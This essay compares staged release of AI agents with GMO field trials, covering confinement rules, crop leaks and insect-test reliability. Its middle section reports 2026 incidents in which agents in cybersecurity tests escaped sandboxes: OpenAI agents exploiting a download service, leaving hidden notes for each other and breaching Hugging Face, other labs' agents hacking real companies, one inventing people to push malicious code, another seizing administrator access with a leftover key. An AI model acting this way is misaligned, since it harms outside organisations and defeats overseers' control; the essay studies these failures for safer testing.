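# Staged Release of AI Agents from Sandboxes to Open Environments: What GMO Field Trials Teach

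## Two technologies released in stages

Staged release means letting a new technology out of a closed test environment in steps, each larger or less supervised than the last. Biologists and regulators have worked this way with genetically modified organisms since the 1970s, moving them from the laboratory to the glasshouse, then to small guarded plots outdoors, then to ordinary farms. Developers of AI agents, which are programs that act on computers with little human direction, now do something similar. They test an agent in a sealed computing environment before giving it access to real systems and people.

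For both groups, opening up a test makes it more informative but less safe. A closed test is safe because it cuts the subject off from the world, and its results may mislead for the same reason. A well-sealed glasshouse keeps pollen in, but it also keeps out the wind, wild insects and neighbouring crops that affect what the plant does on a farm. An agent on a computer with no network connection can't damage anything on the internet, but testing it there doesn't show what it would do with internet access.

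Philippe Kourilsky, a French molecular biologist, attended the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of gene splicing, and afterwards wondered how anyone could find out the real danger "without taking a minimum of risk". Fredrickson (1991) opens *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, a history of the meeting, with that remark. *Trust in Science*, an essay on bans in genetics, explains that the problem was especially acute in this field because the research requires microbes, which are hard to handle and multiply in a suitable environment. Studying the danger already meant exposing people to a little of it. Staged release is a compromise in which you accept a small risk, measure what happens, and then decide whether to accept a larger one. It works only as well as the measurements from one stage predict what will happen in the next.

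### The terms

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment account. An agent asked to book a flight opens airline websites, compares fares and pays. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that developers build so an agent can act without reaching real outside systems or people. A simple example is a mock airline site that doesn't charge anyone. Open deployment is the use of an agent on real systems, with real users and third parties, as when the booking agent spends a customer's money.

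Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, use "sandbox" more broadly, to include supervised real-world trials that have a boundary and keep a record. They divide a sandbox into eight parts: the thing being tested, a model of its surroundings, a boundary, the inputs and disturbances that the experimenter controls, monitors, ways of intervening, the evidence kept afterwards and the remaining risk. Their example is a warehouse robot on a test stand, with a real gripper and a simulated warehouse. The stand doesn't represent contact with people, so that contact is counted under the remaining risk. These parts would describe a plot of modified maize about as well. The plant is the thing being tested, the strip of empty land around it is the boundary, and the remaining risk includes effects involving insects that didn't visit the plot during the trial.

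A genetically modified organism, or GMO, is a living thing whose genome someone has altered with laboratory techniques. The GMOs most relevant here are crop plants carrying an inserted gene, or transgene, such as cotton with a bacterial gene for an insecticide. A particular insertion of a transgene into a plant's genome is called an event. The maize events MON810 and Bt11 carry versions of the same insecticide gene at different places in the genome, and regulators approved them separately.

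Confinement means the physical and procedural measures that keep a test subject and its effects inside the test, such as paper bags over maize tassels to catch the pollen, or a firewall around an agent's machine. A stage is one step of a release sequence, defined by where the subject may act, at what scale and under what supervision. Growing a crop on a single fenced hectare that inspectors visit is one stage, and selling the seed to any farmer is another. At each stage the tester needs a comparator, which is a reference for judging the new subject. For example, a count of beetles in modified maize means little without a count in the unmodified parent variety next to it. For an agent, the usual comparator is the previous model.

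Closed tests can miss a harm or raise a false alarm. An agent might leave every file alone in the sandbox and then delete a customer's records after release. A toxin might kill caterpillars in a laboratory dish at a dose that no caterpillar would meet in a field. People discover missed harms only if they keep looking after release, and they discover false alarms only if they continue despite the bad result. If a bad result ends the project, nobody finds out whether it was right. Any tally of how well closed tests predict later results will therefore leave out some errors of both kinds.

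### From Asilomar to the farm

In the early 1970s researchers learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms into molecules that a living cell would copy. Some of them worried that modified microbes might spread and cause cancer in people. Vermeer's (2024) study for the research organisation RAND, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recounts that a committee of scientists called for a voluntary worldwide pause on certain experiments, and that university and industry laboratories kept to it. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide whether to lift the pause. They included scientists, lawyers, journalists, government officials and a delegation from the Soviet Union.

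They agreed to resume on two principles, which *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* (Beeckman and Rüdelsheim, 2020) restates. Containment should be an essential part of experimental design, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The participants admitted that the first estimates would be largely intuitive, so Berg et al. wrote in *Summary Statement*, the organisers' account of the conclusions, that they expected scientists to re-examine the match between hazard and containment from time to time. They emphasised biological barriers most, meaning bacteria too delicate to survive outside the laboratory and DNA carriers that could not pass to other hosts. Confinement was therefore partly built into the organism, and scientists could loosen or tighten the rest in light of later evidence.

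The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, turned this into guidelines in 1976. The current edition, NIH (2024), sets out four biosafety levels, from level 1 (least strict) to level 4 (strictest). Each combines working practices, safety equipment and building design. To choose a level, researchers start with the danger of the organism. NIH sorts organisms into four groups, from microbes that cause no disease in healthy adults to those that cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no treatment. Researchers then adjust the level for what they plan to do with the organism. NIH calls this assessment "ultimately a subjective process". Institutions that take NIH money for such research must follow the guidelines or lose that money.

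Plants too big or too numerous for a laboratory have a parallel set of four containment levels, and the lower ones are loose. At the first level, a greenhouse may have a gravel floor and open windows, and NIH only recommends screens. At the second, screens must keep out small flying animals, but NIH still doesn't require a barrier to pollen. NIH allows this where an escape would predictably have little or no effect on the environment, so safety depends more on the organism than on the building.

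These levels sort experiments by hazard, not by stage of release. A harmless tobacco plant can stay at level 1 throughout its time in the laboratory and still require a separate decision before it is moved outdoors. NIH calls this move "deliberate release" and defines it as a planned introduction into the environment.

Those decisions began in the mid-1980s. In November 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency approved small field tests of two strains of bacteria from which the company Advanced Genetic Sciences had deleted genetic material. The natural bacteria help ice form on plants, and EPA (1985) announced that the altered ones could prevent frost damage. Lawsuits and local opposition delayed the tests, as did the discovery that the company's preliminary safety testing had itself released the bacteria. Before it had any permit, the company had injected them live into fruit trees on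 the open roof of its building as part of the safety testing for its application. The first authorised test took place in April 1987, on 2,400 strawberry plants in Contra Costa County, California.

Engineered plants had been tested outdoors first. In May 1986 the US Department of Agriculture authorised a planting of disease-resistant tobacco. Later that year the chemical company Rohm and Haas planted tobacco in Mississippi with an insecticide gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. GEN (1986), a biotechnology trade paper, described this as the world's first field test of an engineered pest-resistant plant. Such plantings became known as confined field trials because they were limited in size and followed rules meant to stop pollen, seed and harvest from leaving the site. ISAAA (1996), an organisation that promotes biotech crops, counted more than 3,500 trials over the following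 decade, at more than 15,000 sites in 34 countries.

Commercial growing followed in the mid-1990s. According to the magazine Delicious Living, the Flavr Savr tomato, engineered to rot more slowly, was approved in 1994, modified soy and maize were first planted in the United States in 1995, and modified soy made up seven per cent of the US soy crop in 1996. The first outdoor trials of modified plants came eleven years after Asilomar, and the first approved food crop about eight years after that. Makers later withdrew or discontinued some varieties that had reached the market, according to the history in the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016).

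### From simulated tools to general release

The stages for releasing agents are newer and less formal, but still recognisable. In the first, the tools are simulated, so when the agent "sends" an email, a program returns a plausible reply without sending anything. Next, the agent works on an isolated machine, where it runs real code and can break real but disposable files. After that, a developer may allow limited internet access, for instance to a short list of approved sites. The company's own staff then begin to use the agent for their work, followed by selected partners and finally anyone who signs up.

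Outsiders most easily overlook the stage when a company uses its own agent internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how to govern this stage, calls it internal deployment and defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. To the public this looks like more testing, but the agent has already left the sandbox and is working on the company's real code alongside real employees. The study argues that internal use may also count as more than testing under the European Union's AI Act, because the Act covers systems that a provider puts into service for its "own use", which could reasonably include a developer running its own agent.

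Agent releases differ from crop releases in two ways. An approved crop spreads slowly because seed takes seasons to multiply, whereas a developer can take an agent from a few partners to the general public in a day. Agents also lack a unit as settled as the crop's event, which stays the same from the first plot to the last farm. Developers change an agent's instructions, its tools and sometimes the underlying model between stages, so a reassuring sandbox result may come from a slightly different agent than the one users get.

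Some AI developers have adopted the vocabulary of biosafety. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, loosely based its AI Safety Levels on the American biosafety levels, borrowing the practice of sorting by hazard and applying stricter safeguards to more dangerous models. The GMO record is more useful for working out how to move from a closed test to an open one.

### What others have drawn from GMO regulation

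Asilomar gets most of the attention in comparisons with AI. *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), which Katja Grace wrote for MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, set out to check whether scientists there really spotted a danger and prevented it, and what the case might teach about AI. Grace interviewed two of the organisers, Paul Berg and David Baltimore. Vermeer accepts that Asilomar succeeded, and attributes this to circumstances, because a small community of researchers broadly agreed about the risks and argued over narrow technical questions. When scientists later called for a halt to editing human embryos, the debate also involved ethics, far more people had a stake, and the consensus broke down. Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to hold without agreement on the risks, and points out that many signatories of a 2023 call for one ignored it themselves.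 The argument is persuasive about moratoria but has little bearing on staged release, because a moratorium stops everyone at the same stage.

Other writers look at regulators and disagree on the lesson. *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a Microsoft podcast with Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz, discusses the American choice in the 1980s to regulate the products of genetic engineering rather than the technique itself. Alta Charo, a law professor, explains that the checks get stricter as a product gets less familiar. A new drug needs approval before sale, while a food much like existing foods can go on the market and be withdrawn if problems appear. Daniel Kluttz of Microsoft says his team takes a similar approach to AI and looks harder at novel uses. IDM's *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* recommends nearly the opposite. It proposes Australia's system as a model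 for AI, in which a single regulator must approve every dealing with gene technology, with extensive consultation before anything is released outdoors.

Which of them is right for agents depends on how far we can trust familiarity. Charo's rule works when a new product, such as a slightly better maize, resembles an old one closely enough for the old one's record to count. It works poorly for a new model that can carry out tasks its predecessor could not, even if the model sits in the same product and its documented use looks the same. On the other hand, a regulator that had to approve every new use of a general-purpose agent would face an enormous queue.

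The closest comparison to staged release is in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which draws on rules for pesticides and chemicals that require evidence before a trial and limit its scale. Before testing an unregistered pesticide in the field, an American manufacturer needs an experimental use permit, the same kind that the frost bacteria received in 1985. The applicant must submit the results of any appropriate earlier tests, including effects on plants and animals that the product isn't meant to harm, and the permit sets the conditions of the trial. A company that wants to test-market a new chemical must tell the regulator the maximum quantity it will make and the maximum number of people who will receive it or come into contact with it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes similar limits on who may use a powerful AI system inside the company that built it, and for what.

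*Genetically Modified Organisms*, an essay, describes the crops as a technology that most scientists considered safe but that still met warnings of planet-wide catastrophe, and presents them as a "precautionary tale" for AI governance.

The RAND, Microsoft and pesticide comparisons are about rules and institutions. They don't compare the measured results of crop trials, such as how often pollen escaped or how often a glasshouse result held up in a field, with the results of agent tests. We can compare the two records by asking four questions about each technology. Does confinement hold? Does the closed test predict what happens in the open, given that an agent, unlike a plant, may recognise that it is being tested and act differently? Who decides on the next stage, and by what rule? After release, does anyone notice harm that the earlier stages missed while there is still time to recall the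 crop or agent?

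## Keeping a test confined, and how often tests leaked

A test that leaks becomes a release before anyone has decided to make one. Field trials have no walls, so genes can leave a plot in pollen, which wind or insects carry to related plants nearby, or in seed, which can travel much farther in a lorry, a harvester or a bird. The rules for confined field trials try to block both routes.

### How growers confine a field trial

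The main measure against pollen spread is an isolation distance, a gap between the trial and the nearest plant its pollen could fertilise. Pollen thins out as it travels, so a wide gap makes crossing rare but can't rule it out. Growers often add border rows, a ring of ordinary plants of the same crop that catch some of the pollen. They can also tie bags over the flowers, cut the flowers off before they open, or plant male-sterile varieties, which make no working pollen. Some of these methods limit what researchers can learn. For example, a maize plant without flowers sets no grain, so a trial that removes them can't measure the harvest.

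Seed calls for other precautions. Someone has to clean out the harvester after a trial, or it carries leftover grain to the next field. Researchers must destroy any of the harvest they don't need so that it can't sprout. Some seed falls to the ground anyway and may come up the next year as volunteers, which are plants that nobody sowed. Someone has to go back that season and kill them, preferably before they flower.

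The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the American version of these rules in 2008. The strictest apply to plants that make drugs or industrial chemicals. Their developer needs a permit from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), leaves a wider strip of fallow ground around the plot, keeps separate machinery and storage for the crop, and trains its staff. More familiar plants need only a notification, in which the developer promises to keep them from persisting outdoors or mixing with other crops, and largely chooses how. USDA approved 959 applications for field trials in 2004, 930 of them notifications, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Controls Over Issuance of Genetically Engineered Organism Release Permits* (2005).

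### What the regulator knew about the plots

For that audit the Inspector General's staff visited 91 trial sites in 22 states. They found 13 breaches of the rules at 11 of the sites, so most developers were doing roughly what they had promised. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the USDA agency that authorises trials, did worse than the developers. It didn't always know where the trials were. For some it had only a state and a county, and it didn't ask every developer afterwards where the plots were or whether they had been planted. It also approved notifications without reading the developer's containment plan, which the developer could explain orally if inspectors later chose to visit the site.

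The auditors also found two large harvests of drug-producing plants that had sat in storage at the trial sites for over a year without the agency's knowledge. Some developers left harvested plants in the field for months, with the seeds exposed to animals and weather. One grew an unapproved edible crop in an open field, where passers-by could have picked and eaten it.

Inspections fell short partly because two units of APHIS shared them. The biotechnology unit decided which trials needed a visit, and the plant quarantine unit supplied most of the inspectors but carried out fewer than half of the visits requested. An APHIS official had told the press that inspectors would visit every site growing drug-producing crops five times in the growing season and twice in the next. They made fewer visits than that, and a violation at one such site went undetected because nobody made the follow-up visits.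 The auditors learned of 15 violations. APHIS had enough information to act on 11 of them, but it had entered none of the 11 in its database and had acted on one.

By the time the USDA Office of Inspector General published its audit, APHIS had carried out or begun 23 of the 28 recommendations. APHIS refused to collect containment plans for notifications, arguing that its existing standards protected agriculture well enough. The Inspector General's office replied that this left developers to certify themselves.

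GAO later reported that USDA had recorded 712 violations or possible violations between January 2003 and August 2007, a period with 6,983 permits and notifications. In 98 of them, regulated plant material might have escaped into the environment. Animals that got into the plot or ate the crop accounted for 33 of these, poor isolation or flower control for 21, and storms and other weather for 17.

That comes to about 1.4 possible escapes per hundred authorisations, but I wouldn't lean on the figure.

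Some authorisations never led to a planting, and the Inspector General had already criticised APHIS for publishing a reassuring violation rate calculated from the same kind of total. The count of escapes is also doubtful, because developers reported most of the incidents. USDA's inspectors read records, looked over the field and interviewed people, but they didn't routinely test neighbouring plants for the transgene, so a plot could pass inspection while its pollen fertilised the field next door. In fiscal years 2005 to 2007, they found about 4 per cent of inspected permits and 2 per cent of inspected notifications out of compliance. GAO concluded that nobody knows the total number of unauthorised releases.

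### Six releases into food and feed

Leaks into the food supply are easier to count, because buyers test grain. GAO documented six cases between 2000 and 2008 in which an unauthorised crop got into food, animal feed or crops grown for either use.

| Year | Crop | Cause | Found through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | StarLink maize, approved only as animal feed | Cross-pollination, and mixing of grain after harvest | Outside testing |
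| 2002 | ProdiGene maize, making a drug protein | Cross-pollination and volunteers | USDA inspection |
| 2004 | Syngenta's Bt10 maize | Mislabelled seed | Outside testing |
| 2006 | LibertyLink rice 601 | Not established | Outside testing |
| 2006 | LibertyLink rice 604 | Not established | Outside testing |
| 2008 | Dow's Event 32 maize | Probably seed mixing at one research field | Developer's testing |

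Some of these six incidents involved commercial seed rather than a field trial. Farmers were already growing StarLink commercially, and Syngenta mistakenly sold Bt10 seed as its approved Bt11, enough to plant up to 37,000 acres. The six caused financial damage, sometimes large, but the federal agencies found no harm to human or animal health in any of them.

ProdiGene's case came closest to a textbook failure of confinement. The company was testing maize that made a protein for a pig vaccine, and in 2002 USDA inspectors found a few of the plants growing among soybeans. The department ordered ProdiGene to remove them, but the soybeans were harvested before it did and went into a grain elevator holding 500,000 bushels. USDA caught the mistake before any soybeans left the elevator and had all of them destroyed. In a separate incident that year, it ordered the destruction of 155 acres of ordinary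 maize that pollen from ProdiGene's maize might have reached. The company paid a $250,000 fine and the cost of the soybeans, and accepted outside audits. Two years later inspectors found signs of another escape, and ProdiGene eventually agreed never to apply for another field trial.

In July 2006, Bayer CropScience told USDA that it had found genetic material from LibertyLink 601, a herbicide-tolerant rice it had developed, in Cheniere, a conventional long-grain variety. Both had grown at a research station affiliated with Louisiana State University between 1999 and 2001. If the leak happened there, it went unnoticed for about five years. Investigators couldn't establish whether seed had mixed or pollen had crossed, or even whether it had happened at the station.

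Japan banned American long-grain rice, and new European testing rules effectively ended Europe's imports of it. An estimate prepared for Greenpeace, which campaigns against such crops, put the worldwide cost between $741 million and $1.285 billion. Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay American growers up to $750 million. Yet USDA had approved the leaked rice in November 2006, four months after Bayer's report, because it closely resembled a variety already approved. The leak caused these losses regardless of whether the rice was safe to eat.

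The wheat found in Oregon in 2013 had gone unnoticed for even longer. A farmer noticed wheat plants that survived the weedkiller glyphosate, and tests identified them as a type that Monsanto had stopped testing outdoors by 2005 and never sold. Japan and South Korea suspended some purchases of American wheat. USDA closed its investigation in 2014 without learning how the plants got there, and Monsanto paid about $2.4 million to settle with growers.

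### What a sandbox isolates

An agent's sandbox is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one and that the tester can wipe afterwards. It has to control which outside network addresses, if any, programs inside it can reach. It also has to control credentials, the passwords and digital keys that would let the agent act as somebody with access elsewhere. The tester decides which files the agent can see, and normally gives it copies so that the originals are safe if it deletes a file. The sandbox should also cut the agent off from other machines, including the tester's internal systems and other agents' sandboxes.

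Complete isolation is rarely practical, because the agent has to exchange text with the model that drives it, which usually runs elsewhere. For cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends allowing only that connection by default and keeping its access key outside the sandbox. Many tasks need other connections, for example to install software. OpenAI let its sandboxes fetch software packages through an internal download service. The agents had no internet connection of their own, but they could connect to a machine that had one.

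The leaks that developers disclosed in 2026 all came from cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to break into a practice target so that the tester can judge how dangerous the agent might be. Agents are harder to confine in these tests than in most others because they are told to attack something, and the testers have usually switched off the filters that block hacking in the public product. The leak rate in these tests is therefore a poor guide to how often agents would leak when doing other work, such as booking flights.

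### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told the agents to exploit a software weakness and bring back a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) reported that they got out through a previously unknown flaw in the download service and went to Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions.

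They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 secrets stored there.

OpenAI had had warnings for weeks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) begins its chronology on 12 May, when an agent in training used the download service to leave a note for other agents, although the service wasn't supposed to allow communication. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. Axios reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

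On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the download service down. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it and the tests resumed, but the leaders of that response didn't know about the agents' message board. By 8 July agents were back on the internet, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems and made it public on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI started an investigation on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the intrusion a day later, nine days after the break-in and eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access.

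### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have obtained internet access. Six of those runs, across three incidents, had ended in unauthorised access to real organisations. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the agent that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when in fact the internet was open, and set no limits on where it could look for the hidden answer.

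In four of the runs, the agent attacked a company that happened to share the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed in about an hour, and then used one victim's credentials to get into a security company. In the last, the agent broke into a company's web application and stopped only when it concluded the target was real.

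The earliest of these runs was in April. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, found the three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

While assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic also found a set of runs that its first search had missed. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. This incident, which had gone unnoticed until August, brought the total to four incidents and seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, far beyond cybersecurity tests. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

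Meta's case became public on 6 August, when the company confirmed it to Fortune (2026). Irregular had again run the test and again left internet access open by mistake. The agent got into another company's systems and, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), altered them. Irregular said the fault was the same one Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Meta hasn't said when the test ran, so it is unknown how long the breach took to discover.

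Google's agents had entered the systems of three companies in May, also in a test by Irregular. They mistook the companies for authorised targets and, by Google's account, stopped once they determined that the systems were real. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google notified the companies and found no damage. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google heard about the incidents only at the end of July and didn't think they required public disclosure. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September.

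Counting the companies involved overstates the number of separate failures. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the tester Irregular, traces the later disclosures to a single scenario in which the agent had to attack a fictional company. The instructions gave the company's name and its addresses inside the test network, but the name matched a real web domain. That scenario doesn't account for every incident, since Anthropic's three July incidents each involved a different scenario. The open internet connection was the more general fault.

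### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of leak, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download the tools they needed. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had told the agents to solve the challenge, but hadn't told them to leave the rest of the internet alone or not to deceive people.

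In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no harm from the incidents, though it admits that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and shut down every run within an hour. This was by far the fastest detection of the group, but it came from general network monitoring because nobody was watching the test itself.

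The leak rates differ widely. Anthropic's first review found six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular reports fewer than one incident per 10,000 advanced simulations. AISI's figure is one in 12. Open internet access and the choice of models probably explain some of the gap. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI found, although it took part in only 43 of the 122 runs. A low average over many thousands of runs can hide a high rate for one capable model on one hard task.

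The agent figures have an advantage over the crop figures because testers keep a transcript of each run and can search old tests for leaks that nobody noticed at the time. USDA can't go back and sample pollen from 2003. But transcripts help only if someone reads them, and Anthropic began its search because another company's tests were found to have leaked.

### Why the tests leaked

Several of the causes are ordinary human errors, which look similar in both fields. Syngenta sold the wrong maize because someone had mislabelled seed containers. Irregular's agents attacked a real company because its engineers had chosen a name that was already in use. The engineers normally check for this, but the real site was obscure and they missed it. A check can also go out of date as people register new domains. In both cases a second barrier would have limited the damage. Anthropic concedes that it had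 relied largely on one barrier, the configuration of the test environment.

Unclear responsibility also contributed. At APHIS, one unit requested inspections that another didn't carry out. Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular, and accepts that either side could have checked it before the runs began. The two had reason to agree explicitly on internet access, because a tester may well want it. Johnson (2026), in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, reports Irregular's view that a full test of hacking ability requires it. Sharing a tester can also spread the same fault to several developers. Press coverage quoted by the blogger Willison (2026) links Irregular to an incident at OpenAI too, which would bring the number of developers involved to four. Similarly, both LibertyLink rices had been grown at the same Louisiana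 research station.

AISI's failure was relying on an outdated permission. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and by its own account it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Crop regulators also relax the rules for familiar subjects. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the states gave low priority to inspecting the agency's field trials, partly because the insecticides in the plants had already passed a safety review. Relaxing the rules is easier to defend for a crop event, which stays the same from trial to trial, than for a series of ever more capable models.

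A leak can continue even after someone has spotted it. ProdiGene's plants went into the grain elevator after inspectors had found them, and OpenAI's tests continued after the June alert. Material left over from earlier tests also caused trouble in both GMO trials and AI testing. Agents in AISI's test reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online, and at OpenAI a second model found a digital key left over from earlier agents' activity and used it to give itself administrator access. Like volunteer plants, these leftovers should be cleared from the site before the next test.

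The comparison with pollen is limited because an agent that can't finish its task may look for another way to do it, while pollen drifts no harder when the isolation distance is wide. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. In some of AISI's runs, a misconfiguration led the agent to believe that there was no solution within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were sound. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm before each run that the task can be solved.

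## How well laboratory and glasshouse tests predicted the field

Biologists have used two methods to check how often confined tests of GMOs mislead. Some compared laboratory tests for harm to insects with counts of insects in fields, and others grew the same modified plants in glasshouses and outdoors. The insect tests predicted field results fairly well. Glasshouse measurements of how well a plant grows did much worse, and in one wheat experiment the field result was the opposite of the glasshouse result.

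### Feeding tests on insects

Most of the evidence on harm to other species concerns Bt crops, which make an insecticidal protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. *The food and environmental safety of Bt crops* (Koch, Ward and colleagues, 2015), a review by Monsanto staff, describes how the protein kills insects, which must eat it to be harmed. Enzymes in a caterpillar's gut cut the protein into its active form, which attaches to specific receptor molecules on the gut wall and opens pores there. The gut cells then take in water and burst. Animals without the right receptors are not harmed, so some Bt proteins kill mainly caterpillars and others mainly beetles.

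Before a Bt crop goes on sale, laboratory staff expose a few non-target species (those the crop isn't meant to harm, such as ladybirds) to the Bt protein or to plant tissue containing it. These species stand in for many others, and staff typically use more than ten times the exposure they expect in the field. Duan, Lundgren and colleagues (2009), in *Extrapolating non-target risk of Bt crops from laboratory to field*, explain that the tests should err on the side of caution, because a false alarm leads to another, more realistic test, whereas a finding of no harm may end the testing. The high exposure also gives some protection to untested species that may be more sensitive than the stand-ins.

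To find out whether this works, Duan and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. They collected 74 laboratory studies with 284 observations and 52 field studies with 1,514. The field studies compared Bt maize, cotton, potato, rice and aubergine with ordinary versions of the same crops, all without insecticide sprays. The laboratory studies recorded how many animals survived or how long they lived, while the field studies counted how many animals were there. To put both on one scale, the team calculated an effect size for each observation:

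*d* = (average with Bt − average without Bt) ÷ standard deviation

A negative *d* means fewer animals or shorter lives with Bt. If ordinary plots average 20 beetles, Bt plots average 15, and the standard deviation between plots is 10, then *d* is −0.5. The meta-analysis gives more weight to the more precise observations.

For Bt proteins aimed at caterpillars, laboratory tests correctly predicted that non-target moths and butterflies would be scarcer in Bt fields and that other plant-eating insects would not be significantly affected. Animals that feed on dead matter did better with Bt in the laboratory but not outdoors, probably because the ordinary laboratory diet was low in protein. For Bt proteins aimed at beetles, neither the laboratory nor the field studies found significant harm to any group.

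The predictions were less reliable for parasitoids, which are insects, often small wasps, whose young grow inside or on another insect and kill it. When researchers fed Bt protein directly to parasitoids, they saw no significant harm, yet parasitoids were scarcer in Bt fields. Other laboratory tests included the food chain by giving parasitoids caterpillars that had eaten Bt protein. Those tests did show harm, although less than the field studies did.

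For predators, laboratory tests predicted field results less well when they included the food chain. Tests that fed Bt directly to predators found no significant effect, which matched the field. Predators that ate Bt-fed prey survived less well in the laboratory, but their numbers didn't fall significantly in the field. Duan and colleagues suggest that some predators avoid sickly caterpillars when they have a choice, which they may not have in a laboratory dish.

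The team concluded that the laboratory tests were on average either accurate or too cautious, provided that they included indirect exposure to the toxin. The evidence for "too cautious" is weaker than it looks, because *d* depends on how much the measurements vary. Larvae of the same age on the same diet usually vary less than insects in a field, so an equal percentage loss gives a larger *d* in the laboratory. The average across crops also hides a loss in cotton, where Wolfenbarger, Naranjo and colleagues (2008), in *Bt Crop Effects on Functional Guilds of Non-Target Arthropods*, found fewer predators in Bt fields than in unsprayed fields of ordinary cotton.

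A larger review of field evidence found similar results for maize. Meissle, Naranjo and Romeis (2022), in *Does the growing of Bt maize change abundance or ecological function*, assembled more than 7,200 records from 233 field experiments. In unsprayed fields, 36 of the 39 animal groups analysed showed no significant difference between Bt and ordinary maize. The other three were scarcer in Bt maize. Two of these, the braconid wasps and the tachinid flies, include parasitoids of the European corn borer, the main pest the maize is meant to kill. When the researchers left out corn borer parasitoids, caterpillar-killing Bt maize had almost exactly zero effect on the remaining parasitoids.

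The result for the third group, rove beetles, depended heavily on which studies the team included, and laboratory tests on these beetles had found no toxicity. The result may be due to chance, since 39 comparisons at the usual threshold of significance should produce about two false positives.

The loss of the wasps is less alarming because a wasp that lives only on corn borers will decline whenever farmers get rid of corn borers, by any method. Meissle and colleagues also found more predators in Bt maize than in ordinary maize sprayed with pyrethroids, a common class of insecticide, so how harmful the crop looks depends on what it is compared with. Still, the wasps did decline, and tests that fed them the protein directly did not predict it.

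### The monarch butterfly

The best-known laboratory warning came after farmers had begun to grow Bt maize. In *Transgenic pollen harms monarch larvae*, Losey, Rayor and Carter (1999) dusted milkweed leaves with maize pollen and fed them to monarch caterpillars, which live on milkweed. Caterpillars on leaves with Bt pollen ate less, grew more slowly and died more often than those on leaves with ordinary pollen or none. Milius reported in Science News that about half of the caterpillars that ate Bt pollen died within four days, while all those that ate ordinary pollen survived.

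Some harm to caterpillars was unsurprising because the protein kills them. According to *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, a 2022 review, American regulators had considered butterflies before approving the maize, but concentrated on endangered species and judged the Karner blue butterfly to be at low risk. Publicity about the monarch led industry and regulators to organise joint research into whether the laboratory result meant harm in the field.

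Harm in the field depends on how much pollen lands on milkweed and whether caterpillars are there to eat it. Parrott Lab's *gmo corn kills monarch butterflies*, a combative page from a University of Georgia laboratory, objects that the 1999 team did not measure how much the caterpillars ate or compare it with field conditions. It adds that maize sheds its pollen when few monarch caterpillars are present, and that the pollen sample contained crushed anthers, the flower parts that produce pollen.

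The anthers can't explain all the harm to caterpillars. In *Field deposition of Bt transgenic corn pollen*, Hansen Jesse and Obrycki (2000) used milkweed plants on which pollen had settled naturally in a maize field. After 48 hours, 20 per cent of the caterpillars on plants with Bt pollen had died, compared with 3 per cent on plants without pollen and none on plants with ordinary pollen. This shows that a dose found in a real field can kill, but not how many wild monarchs encounter that dose.

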